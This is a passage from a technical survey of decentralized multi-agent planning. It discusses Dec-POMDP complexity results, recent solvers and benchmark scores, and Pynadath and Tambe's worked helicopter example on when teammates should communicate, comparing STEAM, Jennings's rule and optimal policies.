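Neither agent knows which square the other saw. The team can avoid ever losing a point only if both agents memorised the same correct tiling beforehand. The best expected reward is therefore 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and a program that could optimise every two-agent task could also solve every tiling puzzle. The task is hard because the information is divided between agents that cannot talk. It would be easy for a single agent that saw both squares, since that agent could name any allowed pair of tiles without having a tiling of the whole board.

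Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the hardest ones, including this one, have none. The proof rests on no unproved assumption, so it still holds after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time), which Lance Fortnow (October 2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in a longer version of the paper with the same title, point out that the stronger claim that the worst cases take more than exponential time does depend on an unproved belief, that guessing helps with problems that take exponential time.

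The longer version also extends the result to two agents whose observations together reveal the whole state. Any information about the squares that the task keeps in its state must then be visible to at least one agent, so the task keeps only one randomly chosen bit of each square's position. After naming their tiles, the agents must repeat their squares' positions bit by bit, and the task uses these repetitions to work out how the squares are related. An agent that lies risks a penalty, because it does not know which of its bits the task has kept.

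Oliehoek and Visser cite a proof that finding a joint policy guaranteed to come within a fixed distance of the optimum is also NEXP-hard. This applies equally to BDI teams, because a computer could follow any quick, reliable method for writing plans that always come close to the best joint reward, and the proof rules that out. Tasks with no time limit are harder still, because no algorithm can solve all of them, even for a single agent.

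All of these results concern the worst case over every possible task, so they don't imply that any particular mission is hard. Helicopter missions, for example, rarely resemble the tiling puzzles used in the hardness proofs. It is more useful to know which features of a task make it hard.

### What sensing and free messages change

Pynadath and Tambe classify tasks by what the agents can observe and by the cost of communication. The table gives the complexity of finding the best joint policy in each case. P-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms. For NP-complete problems, a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one. PSPACE-complete problems need only polynomial memory, but the known exact algorithms take exponential time.

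| Messages | Each agent sees the full state | Only the pooled observations reveal the state | Even pooled observations do not reveal it | Nobody observes anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Possible, with any cost | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Free | P-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |

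When every agent sees the full state, each can look up the same joint action and carry out its own part, so messages add nothing and the task is the same as a single-agent one. Messages also add nothing when no agent observes anything, because the agents have no observations to share. Each policy is then a fixed sequence of actions, which is short enough to guess and check.

Free messages change the complexity in the two middle columns. Pynadath and Tambe prove that if messages don't reduce the reward, a team can do no better than to have every agent report every observation. Agents that know every observation can work out what the members of a team that reports less would have said and done, and do the same, so reporting everything never loses reward. Once everyone has the same information, the team is in effect one agent that chooses joint actions and receives joint observations. It can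 keep a belief state because it knows the whole joint action, and it doesn't need one if the pooled observations reveal the state.

Pynadath and Tambe conclude that designers gain a lot by adding sensors and investing in communication. But the proof assumes that messages arrive instantly and correctly, and that everyone knows this. In the cargo mission a transport may not receive the signal that a path is clear, so the mission belongs in the NEXP-complete part of the table. The worst case is no easier when sending a message reduces the joint reward, since the penalty might be too large for messages to be worth sending. Even if an agent only has to decide whether to announce that a goal has been reached, the calculation Pynadath and Tambe derive takes time exponential in the horizon.

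An easier planning problem may have a worse solution. Removing every sensor from the helicopters, for example, would make the problem NP-complete instead of NEXP-complete, but the team would have to act without any observations.

Polynomial time here means polynomial in the number of states, which is itself exponential in the number of features that describe them. Suppose each of six helicopters can be at one of 20 places, flying or crashed, and scouting or carrying cargo. That gives 80 possibilities per helicopter and 80⁶, or about 262 billion, for the team. Storing a one-byte value for each state would take 262 gigabytes, and adding a mission clock with 100 settings would raise this to 26 terabytes. The optimiser would also have to compare the joint actions in each state, and there are 729 of these if every helicopter has three choices. A P-complete problem of this size can be as impractical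 to solve as a NEXP-complete one with fewer states.

### What structure buys

Tasks of this size often have structure. A helicopter's next position depends mostly on its own position and action, so a modeller can describe each helicopter separately, along with the few ways in which one affects another. Oliehoek and Visser call such a model factored. It can be far shorter than a table of 262 billion states, but it is still hard to solve. Solving it becomes easier only if the agents themselves are independent in certain ways.

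Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, give the example of two robots that want to meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each robot knows its own position but can't see the other, and its moves sometimes fail. The robots do not affect each other's movements (independent transitions) or what the other observes (independent observations), and their two positions together make up the whole state. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that under these conditions a robot can choose its best move using only its current position and the time, because its earlier positions give it no information about where its partner is. On a grid of 100 squares with 20 time steps, each robot's policy is a table of 2,000 entries.

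Small changes break these conditions. If the robots can push an obstacle aside, two robots pushing it from opposite sides affect each other's movements. If they carry flashlights, one robot's light changes what the other sees. Goldman and Zilberstein conjecture that if some of the state is hidden from both robots, each needs its whole history again, even when transitions and observations are independent.

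In *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, Allen and Zilberstein work out how much each kind of independence affects the complexity of optimising joint reward. They assume throughout that the agents' observations together reveal the state.

- If transitions, observations and rewards are all independent, the task splits into one problem for each agent, and each is P-complete.
- If transitions and observations are independent but the reward depends on what the agents do together, as it does for the robots, the problem is NP-complete.
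- If only the rewards are independent, the problem is NEXP-complete, the same as without any independence.

In some tasks the agents mostly work alone, but an event in one agent's work can change what another's actions achieve. For example, one agent may have to finish a subtask before another can succeed at the next. These tasks are also NEXP-complete, even when the rewards are independent and each agent knows its own part of the state. However, the proof needs the number of these dependencies to grow in proportion to the number of states. If it grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, the worst-case complexity drops to the level of NP.

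The cargo mission has links of this kind, because a scout that secures a path makes it safer for the transports. There are only three paths, so the links are few, which should help. But in Allen and Zilberstein's model, an agent that acts always finds out whether the event it depended on has occurred, whereas a transport may never learn that a scout has crashed. The helicopters are therefore less independent than the special cases require, and an optimiser would have to approximate or restrict what it optimises. A BDI team plan could provide the restriction, though deciding which helicopter fills which role in a fixed plan is also a hard problem.

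### Solving once, flying many times

All this computation happens before the mission. Oliehoek and Visser describe one computer calculating the joint policy and giving each agent its part to carry out. If the policy is a tree, the agent follows one branch per observation and reads off the action. This is less work than a plan interpreter does in one cycle, because the agent has no events to match or contexts to check.

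A BDI agent therefore reacts no faster than an agent with a finished policy, but it avoids computing that policy and storing an action for every history. With two observations per step, a full policy for 30 steps has about a billion entries for each agent, which take up some 270 megabytes at two bits per action. For 40 steps it needs about 275 gigabytes. A plan library doesn't grow this way, because a plan's context refers to a few current beliefs, such as whether the last scout has crashed, and not to the order in which everything else happened. But the developer has to judge which parts of the past matter.

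A team can reuse a policy as long as the model stays the same, which spreads the computation over many missions. If a probability changes, such as each scout's chance of success, the team must either run the optimiser again or fly with a policy computed for the old numbers, just as a BDI team may fly with an outdated plan. Optimisation is most attractive for a mission that a team repeats hundreds of times in stable conditions, and least attractive for one that it learns about ten minutes before take-off.

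Some methods do part of the optimisation during the mission. Oliehoek and Visser describe one in which the agents build and solve a small game at each step, covering only the next decision and using an estimate of the value of everything after it. The team does not need a complete policy in advance, but its agents have to compute while the world changes, which Bratman and colleagues wanted to avoid.

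### How far solvers reach

Most solvers that handle long horizons limit what an agent may remember. In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024), each agent bases its action on the step number and its most recent observations, at most three in the experiments. In Dec-Tiger, a standard test task, a tiger is behind one of two doors. At each step, two agents can each listen, which gives an unreliable hint, or open a door. Over 100 steps, an unrestricted policy would have to cover about 10³⁰ histories, while a policy with a memory of three observations covers at most eight cases per step, or 800 in all.

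Their solver then uses A-star search to build a joint policy one decision at a time, starting from the first step. It estimates how much reward the best completion of each unfinished policy could bring, and extends the most promising one next. An exact version must keep every unfinished policy that might still turn out to be best. Koops and colleagues discard the ones that fall behind, which ensures that the search ends but removes the guarantee of finding the optimum.

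Solving an easier version of the task, in which the agents periodically learn the true state, gives an upper bound on the reward of any joint policy, because extra information can't lower the best achievable reward. On Box Pushing, where two agents earn most by pushing a large box together, the solver's policy for 100 steps scores 2,433.5 and the bound is 2,453.4, so the policy is within 1% of the optimum, whose exact value is unknown. Three quick runs of the solver took 9 seconds in total on a desktop computer, and three slower, more careful runs took 401 seconds. An earlier exact method reached only 10 steps on this task.

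The results are weaker elsewhere. On a task where two agents move around a small grid, the best policies for long horizons need moves that look bad in the short run, and the solver tends to miss these policies. At 50 steps, its quick version scored 37.5, worse than the 40.5 of an older genetic algorithm, and its careful version ran out of memory. On Dec-Tiger, Koops and colleagues note that remembering four observations allows better policies at some horizons but creates too many candidates for their search to find them.

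Newer solvers mostly accept a weaker guarantee or a narrower class of tasks. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) introduces a solver for large tasks in which actions have deterministic effects. It would not cover the cargo mission as it stands, because a scout's survival is a matter of chance. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, allow chance effects but give each agent only a small number of memory states. At every step, the agent's policy takes the step number, the current observation and the current memory state, and returns an action and the next memory state. The optimisation determines what each memory state represents.

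The algorithm improves one agent's policy at a time while the others stay fixed, and repeats until no agent can gain by changing alone. The resulting joint policy is a local optimum and may be far from the best. Sinha and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose *a* or *b*. The team gets 2 if both choose *a* and 6 if both choose *b*, but loses 10 if they differ. Suppose both begin by choosing *a* 90% of the time. With such a partner, the expected reward is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 for *a* and 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.4 for *b*. The first agent therefore settles on *a*, the second does the same, and the team gets 2 instead of 6.

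To avoid this, the algorithm at first gives high rewards more weight than their probability justifies, so that the chance of 6 outweighs the likelier loss. It gradually reduces this bias to zero, and the final policy maximises ordinary expected reward. The algorithm also changes each policy only partly in each round, so that it does not discard potentially valuable situations early. On Box Pushing with 100 steps, the full method scored 2,352, while every version without the bias, the partial changes or both scored below 800.

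The next table shows the scores of Sinha and colleagues' method at 100 steps for different numbers of memory states. The last two columns give the best result among the earlier solvers they compare it with and the upper bound reported by Koops and colleagues.

| Task | 1 state | 2 states | 3 states | 4 states | Best earlier solver | Upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dec-Tiger | −123.0 | 120.3 | 145.1 | 152.0 | 170.9 | 206.4 |
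| Box Pushing | 2,228.6 | 2,352.2 | 2,410.7 | 2,421.3 | 2,433.5 | 2,453.4 |
| Mars Rovers | 252.6 | 252.0 | 253.9 | not tested | 249.9 | 265.7 |

An agent with one memory state can't remember past observations and reacts only to the current one and the step number. Such agents do very badly on Dec-Tiger, because a single hint about the tiger is unreliable and an agent has to combine several before it opens a door. Adding a second memory state raises the reward from -123 to 120. On Mars Rovers, where two vehicles take samples at four sites, memory makes almost no difference, and agents without it beat the earlier solvers. On Box Pushing, agents without memory score 8% less than agents with four memory states. Sinha and colleagues conclude that Mars Rovers and Box Pushing are easier than their size suggests and that the field needs test problems that require memory.

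In the policy that the optimiser found for Box Pushing without memory, each agent moves forward if the space ahead is empty. If it then sees the other agent, it turns towards the large box, and when it sees the box it pushes. If one agent's move fails, it ends up pushing its own small box for a minor reward, after which the task starts again. A BDI programmer could have written much the same policy as a few plans with one condition each. On a task like this, optimisation mostly saves the programmer from having to find the rules and check that they work well. On Dec-Tiger, it also has to discover what is worth remembering, which a BDI programmer would do by choosing the agent's beliefs.

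The running time of Sinha and colleagues' method is polynomial in the numbers of states, observations, actions and memory states, and its memory use grows linearly with the horizon. This is consistent with the NEXP result because the method guarantees only a local optimum among policies with limited memory. It was also slower than the earlier solvers on these tasks. Solvers can now handle horizons of a hundred steps or more, up from about ten, but all the tasks in the table have only two agents. These results give little reason to expect such horizons for a company of eight helicopters, where the numbers of joint actions and joint memory states multiply with every aircraft. Methods that learn policies by trial and error in a simulator can handle larger teams, but they don't guarantee an optimal policy either.

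Scoring a given team takes much less computation than finding the best one. Sinha and colleagues show that once the policies are fixed, the state of the world and the agents' memory states together form a Markov chain, and a computer can calculate its expected reward exactly by stepping through it. The same calculation would work for a BDI team if someone wrote the task as a Dec-POMDP and the agents' beliefs and intentions took only a limited number of values. Comparing the team's score with an upper bound on the best possible reward would then show the most the team could be losing. The Box Pushing agents without memory, for example, lose at most 9% of the best possible reward. But the number of memory states grows quickly with the number of beliefs. Twenty yes-or-no beliefs give one agent about a million combinations and two agents about a trillion, so exact scoring of realistic BDI agents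 is practical only if few of their beliefs affect what they do.

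## Exact calculation: when should an agent tell its teammate?

A BDI team's plans and interpreters amount to a joint policy, even if nobody writes it out as a table, because an interpreter that receives the same sequence of observations and messages always reaches the same beliefs, intentions and next action. The team therefore has an expected joint reward, like any other team.

The calculation is slightly more complicated when PRS picks at random among applicable plans, because the same history can lead to different actions. The team's expected reward is then an average over all the joint policies that the random choices could produce. Time also complicates the calculation, because in a model that advances in steps, every agent finishes thinking within the step. Such a model leaves out an interpreter's delays unless the modeller adds them.

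Given a model, a computer can calculate this reward without simulating missions and averaging the results. The answer has no sampling error, but it is exact only for that model.

Pynadath and Tambe carried out this calculation for a single decision, whether an agent should tell its teammate what it has learned. They chose communication because in many systems human experts write the plans for flying and fighting, and the agents only have to work out the coordination. To score a theory of teamwork, they translated it into a rule that specifies which message, if any, an agent sends given what it has observed. They then calculated the team's reward under that rule, keeping the rest of its behaviour the same.

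### Putting a price on messages

Their model is the communicative multiagent team decision problem (COM-MTDP). It is a Dec-POMDP with a set of possible messages for each agent and a price for sending them. Each time step has two phases:

1. Every agent receives its observation and chooses a message, which may be silence.
2. Every agent receives the others' messages and then chooses its action in the world.

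Each agent remembers all its observations and all the messages it has received. The joint reward has two parts:

$$R(s,\mathbf{a},\boldsymbol{\sigma})=R_A(s,\mathbf{a})+R_\Sigma(s,\boldsymbol{\sigma}),\qquad R_\Sigma\le 0$$

The first part is the reward for taking the joint action **a** in state *s*. The second is a zero or negative reward for sending the messages **σ**, so a message is worth sending only if it leads teammates to act better later and the gain exceeds the penalty.

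Goldman and Zilberstein use a closely related model, the Dec-POMDP-Com. The two models are equivalent if agents remember everything, according to Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*. Goldman and Zilberstein point out that the modeller has to decide how to penalise communication. Each sender may incur a penalty for its own message, or the team may incur a single penalty for an exchange in which everybody reports.

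### The competing rules

The simplest rule is never to communicate. The opposite rule comes from the computer scientist Nick Jennings, who turned joint intentions theory into working software. His paper *Controlling Cooperative Problem Solving using Joint Intentions* describes GRATE, a general cooperation framework, and its use in managing electricity transport and diagnosing faults in a particle accelerator's controller. In Pynadath and Tambe's version of Jennings's rule, an agent announces that the team has reached a joint goal as soon as it believes so, regardless of the message's cost or whether the others already know.

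STEAM, the system that Tambe built for helicopter pilots, weighs the two. Suppose an agent knows that the team has finished a joint task, which is worth *B* to the team. If the agent says nothing, there is a probability τ that some teammates don't know, in which case the team stops in a disorderly way and loses *C*ₘₜ, the cost of miscoordinated termination. The expected value of silence is therefore *B* − τ*C*ₘₜ. If the agent sends a message at cost *C*_c, and the message arrives, the value is *B* − *C*_c. Sending is better when

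$$\tau\,C_{mt}>C_c$$

In Tambe's mission examples, pilots do not announce that they have reached a waypoint when visibility is good, because the others have almost certainly noticed and little harm follows if they haven't. They do announce enemy tanks, even though the others have probably seen them, because the penalty if they haven't is severe.

STEAM uses only rough values of low, medium and high for these quantities. The developer supplies the costs, and the agent estimates τ partly by assuming that teammates in the same place see the same things. Tambe also covers the case where an agent is unsure whether an event ends the joint task, for example when a tank may or may not be a threat. If δ is the probability that it does and *C*_n is the nuisance of a false alarm, the agent should announce the end only when δτ*C*ₘₜ > *C*_c + (1 − δ)*C*_n. Otherwise it may send a weaker message reporting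 a possible threat.

Tambe tested the rule by running three versions of the pilots, all with the same costs. Cautious pilots always sent a message, reckless pilots sent one only when the penalty for silence was high, and balanced pilots followed the full rule. Cautious teams sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as balanced ones, and with more than six or seven agents the simulation could no longer run in real time on the one workstation available. A reckless attack company got stuck on its way to the battle position because nobody sent an important message. In another mission, a reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, far fewer than the balanced team sent. When Tambe changed that mission so that the transports arrived late at the rendezvous, the reckless team performed badly but the balanced one did not.

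These runs show that the rule saves a great many messages, but they can't show how close it comes to the best possible rule. For that, Pynadath and Tambe derive a criterion from the model. Suppose agent *i* is the first to learn, at time *t*₀, that the team has reached a joint goal. Let Δ be the difference that one message makes to the reward from then until the horizon *T*:

$$\Delta=E\!\left[\sum_{t=t_0}^{T}R^{t}\,\middle|\,i\text{ sends at }t_0\right]-E\!\left[\sum_{t=t_0}^{T}R^{t}\,\middle|\,i\text{ stays silent}\right]$$

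Both expectations take into account everything agent *i* has observed. The agent sends the message exactly when Δ is at least zero. To calculate Δ, it considers every past that fits its own observations, since those pasts determine what its teammates may know. For each past, it adds up the rewards over every possible future, with and without the message.

Pynadath and Tambe call this rule locally optimal because it makes the best choice at one moment, assuming nobody sends the message at any other time. They show that STEAM's test has the same structure, with one number, τ, replacing the sum over possible pasts and another, *C*ₘₜ, replacing the sum over possible futures. STEAM's test takes constant time, whereas the time needed for the full calculation can grow exponentially with the horizon.

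The last rule in the comparison is the globally optimal policy, which a program finds by searching all communication policies, including those that send the message later.

### Two helicopters and a radar

In the test case, two helicopters, an escort and a transport, fly from position 0 to position 10. An enemy radar stands at one of positions 1 to 8, each equally likely, and neither pilot knows which. The escort is heavily armed, so it flies one position per step and destroys the radar when it gets there. The transport must fly very low to avoid detection, so it covers only half a position per step. Once the radar is gone, the transport can climb and fly one position per step, but if it climbs before then, it is destroyed.

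The escort has one message available, "radar destroyed". The transport may also see the destruction for itself, with probability λe^(−*d*(1−λ)), where *d* is a distance and λ is a setting between 0 and 1 that Pynadath and Tambe call observability. The transport never sees the destruction at λ = 0 and always sees it at λ = 1. For values in between, the probability is lower than λ whenever *d* is above 0. At a distance of 2, it is 18% for λ = 0.5 and 54% for λ = 0.8.

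Consider first a transport that can see nothing. Without a message it flies low all the way and arrives at step 20. If the radar is at position 4, the escort reaches it at step 4, and by step 5 the radar is gone and the escort can report it. The transport is then at position 2.5. It needs eight more steps at normal speed and arrives at step 13, so the message saves seven steps. The model's rules for movement give these results for all eight positions:

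| Radar at | Transport's position when told | Arrival if told | Steps saved |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 13 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 14 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 15 | 5 |

The average saving is 7 steps. The team earns a fixed reward, which Pynadath and Tambe call *r*_T, for each step that the transport spends at its destination. A value of 0.1 is an inference, but it fits their results well. It means silence loses 7 × 0.1 = 0.700 when the transport sees nothing and messages are free, which matches the largest loss they report for silence. If *d* is the distance between the two helicopters just after the strike, the same value also reproduces the average losses of the fixed rules to three decimal places.

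So a message is worth between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on where the radar was. If it costs 0.65, always sending it gains 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05 on average over never sending it. The escort can do better by sending it only when the radar was at one of positions 1 to 5, where the message is worth at least 0.7. After subtracting the message cost, the gains at those positions are 0.25, 0.15, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05, which average 0.081 over all eight positions. The next table compares always sending with this selective policy for several message costs.

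| Cost of a message | Gain from always telling | Gain from telling only when it pays |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.60 | 0.100 | 0.113 |
| 0.65 | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| 0.70 | 0.000 | 0.050 |
| 0.80 | −0.100 | 0.013 |
| 1.00 | −0.300 | 0.000 |

Up to a cost of 0.5, a message is worth sending wherever the radar was, and the two rules give the same result. Above 0.5, the right choice depends on how far the transport still has to fly. STEAM has only one value of *C*ₘₜ for the joint goal of destroying the radar, so for a given message cost it either always reports or never does. A BDI developer could fix this by giving the reporting plan a context such as "the transport is not yet past position 3". However, the developer would need the calculation, or very good judgement, to know that this is the right cutoff when a message costs 0.65, and the cutoff changes with the cost.

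### Losses over all the settings

Pynadath and Tambe repeated the calculation for 121 settings, covering every combination of observability and message cost from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They tried STEAM with a low and a medium cost of miscoordination. The table shows how much reward each rule loses compared with the locally optimal rule.

| Rule | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Silence | 0.160 | 0.700 |
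| Always tell (Jennings) | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| STEAM, low cost of miscoordination | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium cost of miscoordination | 0.083 | 0.587 |

At 0.1 per step, a loss of 0.160 means the transport arrives 1.6 steps later on a flight of up to 20 steps, and a loss of 0.063 means it arrives about 0.6 steps later. STEAM's simple test recovers 48% to 61% of what the fixed rules lose on average.

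Always telling does worst when the transport is certain to see the destruction and a message costs 1, because the message then brings no benefit. Silence does worst when the transport is certain to miss the destruction and a message costs nothing. The two rules have almost identical averages because, across the settings, a message benefits the transport by about 0.499 on average and costs 0.5. This is little evidence about which rule is better, since the result depends on the costs tested. If they had stopped at 0.5, always telling would have beaten silence by about 0.25 on average. A designer should look at the part of the grid that resembles the mission, since nobody claims that the 121 settings are equally common in practice.

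STEAM's averages also indicate where its thresholds lie. The averages can be reproduced by assuming that the low setting reports whenever observability and message cost are both below 0.5, and that the medium setting reports whenever observability is below 0.5, whatever the cost. These thresholds would also explain the largest loss. At an observability of 0.5 with free messages, STEAM sends no message even though the transport usually misses the destruction, which loses exactly 0.587.

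The medium setting leads to the opposite mistake, too much communication, when observability is low and message cost is high. If the transport sees nothing and a message costs 1, this setting still calls for the message, although its benefit averages 0.7. This helps to explain Tambe's earlier observation that a team sometimes sent more messages than it needed, which Tambe treated as an isolated case. Pynadath and Tambe recreated the conditions in their model and found that STEAM tends to communicate too much throughout the region of low observability and high message cost.

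Pynadath and Tambe's program never needed more than 5 seconds to compute the locally optimal rule for a setting. The search for the global optimum always took more than 150 minutes and gained only 0.011 on average, and 0.120 at most. The locally optimal rule is clearly the best trade-off between computing time and performance for this task, but the task has only 2,178 states. They expect the rule to become infeasible on larger problems, where STEAM's constant-time test may be the better choice despite its losses.

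### Waiting to see how the teammate flies

The globally optimal policy does slightly better because, when observability is high, the escort waits one step after destroying the radar and watches the transport before deciding whether to send its message. Nobody had programmed this behaviour. The escort sends the message only if the transport has moved half a position, which shows that it is still flying low. A transport that has moved a full position must have seen the destruction, so the message is unnecessary.

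Suppose the radar was at position 4, the transport has an even chance of having seen the strike, and sending a message subtracts 0.4 from the team's reward. Telling the transport at once changes the reward by 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.4 = −0.05 on average, so under the locally optimal rule the escort stays silent and gains nothing. Waiting gains 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.15 on average, because the escort then sends the message only if the transport needs it. The delay does no harm here, since the transport arrives at step 13 whether it hears the news at step 5 or step 6. If the radar was at an odd-numbered position, the delay sets the transport back one step.

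The escort can't see how the transport is flying, but it can work out the transport's speed from its position at each step. The BDI literature calls this plan recognition, and programmers usually build it in deliberately. Here the search found it by comparing the expected rewards of different policies. The locally optimal rule cannot find it, because it only compares sending the message now with never sending it.

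This is an advantage of optimisation over plans written in advance, but a limited one, because once someone has found the rule, a BDI plan can express it with one condition: "if the transport is still flying low one step after the strike, tell it". A team can therefore discover such a rule by running an optimiser on a small model, then add it to its plan library.

### When mutual belief is not worth its price

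Under joint intentions theory, an agent that discovers that a joint goal is finished must bring about mutual belief that it is finished. In the helicopter model, this happens without a message only when observability is 1, because then both pilots see the radar destroyed and each knows that the other sees it. At any lower observability, mutual belief requires the message, but in many settings under the locally optimal rule the escort sends it only some of the time. For example, at a message cost of 0.65 and an observability of 0, the escort should say nothing if the radar was at position 6, because the message would save only 0.6. Pynadath and Tambe conclude that in such settings a team that always seeks mutual belief earns less than it could.

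Joint intentions theory can be partly defended. Tambe points out that it commits agents to attaining mutual belief but not to doing so by message, so they may use the most efficient way. This allows an escort to wait and watch, but not to leave its partner uninformed for the rest of the flight. The theory also lets agents drop a goal when the reason for it no longer holds, and a designer could make the penalty for communicating part of that reason. The team would then be following an expected-reward calculation expressed as commitments, which is roughly Pynadath and Tambe's position.

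Jennings's rule has one advantage that doesn't show in its average loss. In this task a message does no harm beyond its price, so an escort that always reports can never lose more than the price of one message. The rule also needs no estimate of what the transport can see, whereas the rules that calculate do. If the designer wrongly sets observability to 1, the locally optimal rule never sends a message that has a price, and the loss can approach the full 0.700. A designer who trusts the price of messages more than the model of what the transport can see has good reason to prefer Jennings's cruder rule. Pynadath and Tambe score every rule on the same model that the locally optimal rule uses to decide, so their results don't show how the rules compare when that model is wrong.

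### What the calculation holds fixed

The comparison varies only the messages. The transport always follows the given plan, which is to stay low until it sees the radar destroyed or hears about it. That plan is a poor one in this model, because both pilots know that the radar is never beyond position 8 and that the escort always destroys it. The radar must therefore be gone by step 9, so the transport could climb then, at position 4.5, without having seen or heard anything. It would arrive at step 15 instead of step 20.

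This makes communication much less valuable. A silent team with such a transport already saves five steps, so a message adds only 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 or 0 steps for the eight radar positions, or 2 on average. At 0.1 per step, a message would be worth 0.2 on average instead of 0.7, and no message that cost more than 0.4 would be worth sending. The published losses therefore measure the value of messages only for a team that follows this flight plan. The global optimum is the best only among communication rules. A search that also covered ways of flying would have found the climb at step 9 and gained much more than 0.120.

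Real pilots might still be right to stay low. The climb at step 9 assumes that the radar can't be at position 9 and that the escort never misses. If either assumption is false, the transport may be shot down. Waiting for positive evidence earns less reward in the model but is safer if the model is wrong, and the calculation counts only the reward.

The example also has only two agents, and only one of them can speak, with a single possible message. Pynadath and Tambe expect that in missions with many such decisions the rules would rank the same and the losses would grow, but they did not test this. They also assume that every message arrives immediately and without error. If half of all messages were lost, a message that saves nine steps would be worth 0.45 on average instead of 0.9, and the escort would have to consider repeating it. The COM-MTDP can model noise and delays by changing how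 agents update their beliefs after a message. STEAM handles lost messages more crudely, by having a team leader repeat a request when the others don't answer in time, and Tambe leaves the general problem of unreliable channels open.

The probabilities and rewards for two helicopters on a line fit into a few small tables, but Pynadath and Tambe acknowledge that such a model may not be available for other tasks. They suggest learning its numbers from many recorded runs of the team.

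### Later work on when to speak

Later researchers took up the weak point of the locally optimal rule, the assumption that an agent must speak now or never. Becker and colleagues study teams in which each agent works on its own part of the task, sees that part completely, and earns some reward that depends on what the others do. If any agent decides to communicate, all of them report their states and the team pays a price *C* once. Agent *i*, in state *s*ᵢ, calculates the value of communication as

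$$\mathrm{VoC}=\sum_{s_j}P(s_j)\left[V^*(s_i,s_j)-C-V(s_i,s_j)\right]$$

Here *P*(*s*ⱼ) is the probability that the other agent is in state *s*ⱼ, *V* is the expected reward if both continue as before, and *V*\* is the expected reward if they exchange reports and adopt a new joint policy. The agent starts an exchange when the result is positive.

This basic method assumes that teammates never volunteer information. Becker and colleagues illustrate the problem with a couple planning a meal, in which Alice goes to the shop for ingredients while Bob starts to cook. Under the basic method, Bob should keep phoning to ask whether the car has broken down or the shop has run out. In real life he doesn't, because he knows Alice would ring if something went wrong, so he can infer from her silence that things are probably fine.

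In their small numerical example, agent 1 collects a sample that is equally likely to be type A or type B, and agent 2 has planned its route assuming it is A. The team earns 12 if the assumption is right and 2 if it is wrong, but a warning lets agent 2 change its route and restores the 12. When agent 1 finds a B, sending a message is worth 10 − *C*, so it sends one whenever *C* is below 10. Agent 2 doesn't know what agent 1 has found, and under the basic method it calculates that asking is worth 12 − *C* − 7 = 5 − *C*. When *C* is 4, the team earns 8 if agent 2 always asks. If agent 2 instead relies on agent 1 to report a B, the team needs a message only half the time and earns 10 on average. If neither agent communicates, the team earns 7 on average.

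Carlin and Zilberstein (2009), in *Myopic and Non-myopic Communication under Partial Observability*, extend this kind of reasoning to Dec-POMDPs, where agents may only partially observe even their own part of the task. They identify the same two errors. Agents overlook that a message can wait and that a teammate might send it instead, so they communicate too much. Only the first error can occur in the helicopter task, because the transport has no messages to send. The gap of 0.011 between the locally optimal rule and the global optimum is therefore probably smaller than it would be in a team where every agent can send messages.

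Waiting can also help because information may become more useful later. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011) considers two agents that are trying to meet. They can exchange positions, at a penalty, and then choose a new meeting place. For each distance between them, the method computes the best time for the next exchange. When the penalty is very small, the agents should exchange positions early almost regardless of distance. When it is larger, they should wait longer, and longer still if they start farther apart. In one setting with a distance of 5, the best time is step 4 if the penalty is 1 and step 9 if it is 10. In the helicopter task, by contrast, a transport that is farther from its destination gains more from hearing at once. A single threshold such as STEAM's covers neither pattern, because both depend on where the agents are.

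Roth (2007) instead moves some of the computation into the mission itself. An optimiser first computes a policy for the team as if it were one agent with access to everyone's observations, which is much easier than solving the decentralised problem. During the mission, the agents reason about what their teammates might believe, and they communicate to avoid coordination errors.

Models in which sending a message reduces the team's reward remain in use. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) proves that the Dec-POMDP-Com is equivalent to a model in which agents may at times be unable to communicate, so a modeller can translate either kind of problem into the other. In theory, this removes one restriction of the original helicopter study, but it does not shorten the calculation. Becker and colleagues show that the time needed to calculate the value of one exchange is polynomial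 in the number of states per agent but exponential in the number of agents. If each of eight helicopters could be at one of 20 positions, a pilot would have to consider 20⁷, or 1.28 billion, combinations of positions for the other seven before deciding whether to speak. STEAM's test would still take one multiplication and one comparison.

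## Simulation: one agent in a changing grid world

When a task is too large for exact calculation, researchers usually run the agents many times in a simulator and average the scores. One series of these experiments tested how readily a single agent should give up its plan when the world changes. Bratman and colleagues had argued this question only from example cases.

### A world built to test commitment

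*Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated robot on a grid with tiles, holes and obstacles. The robot earns points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear while it works. The experimenter sets how fast this happens and how the robot divides its time between thinking and moving. Martha Pollack had co-written the 1988 paper on commitment, whose argument depends on how fast the world changes and how long deliberation takes. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesised that the best strategy would depend largely on the environment.

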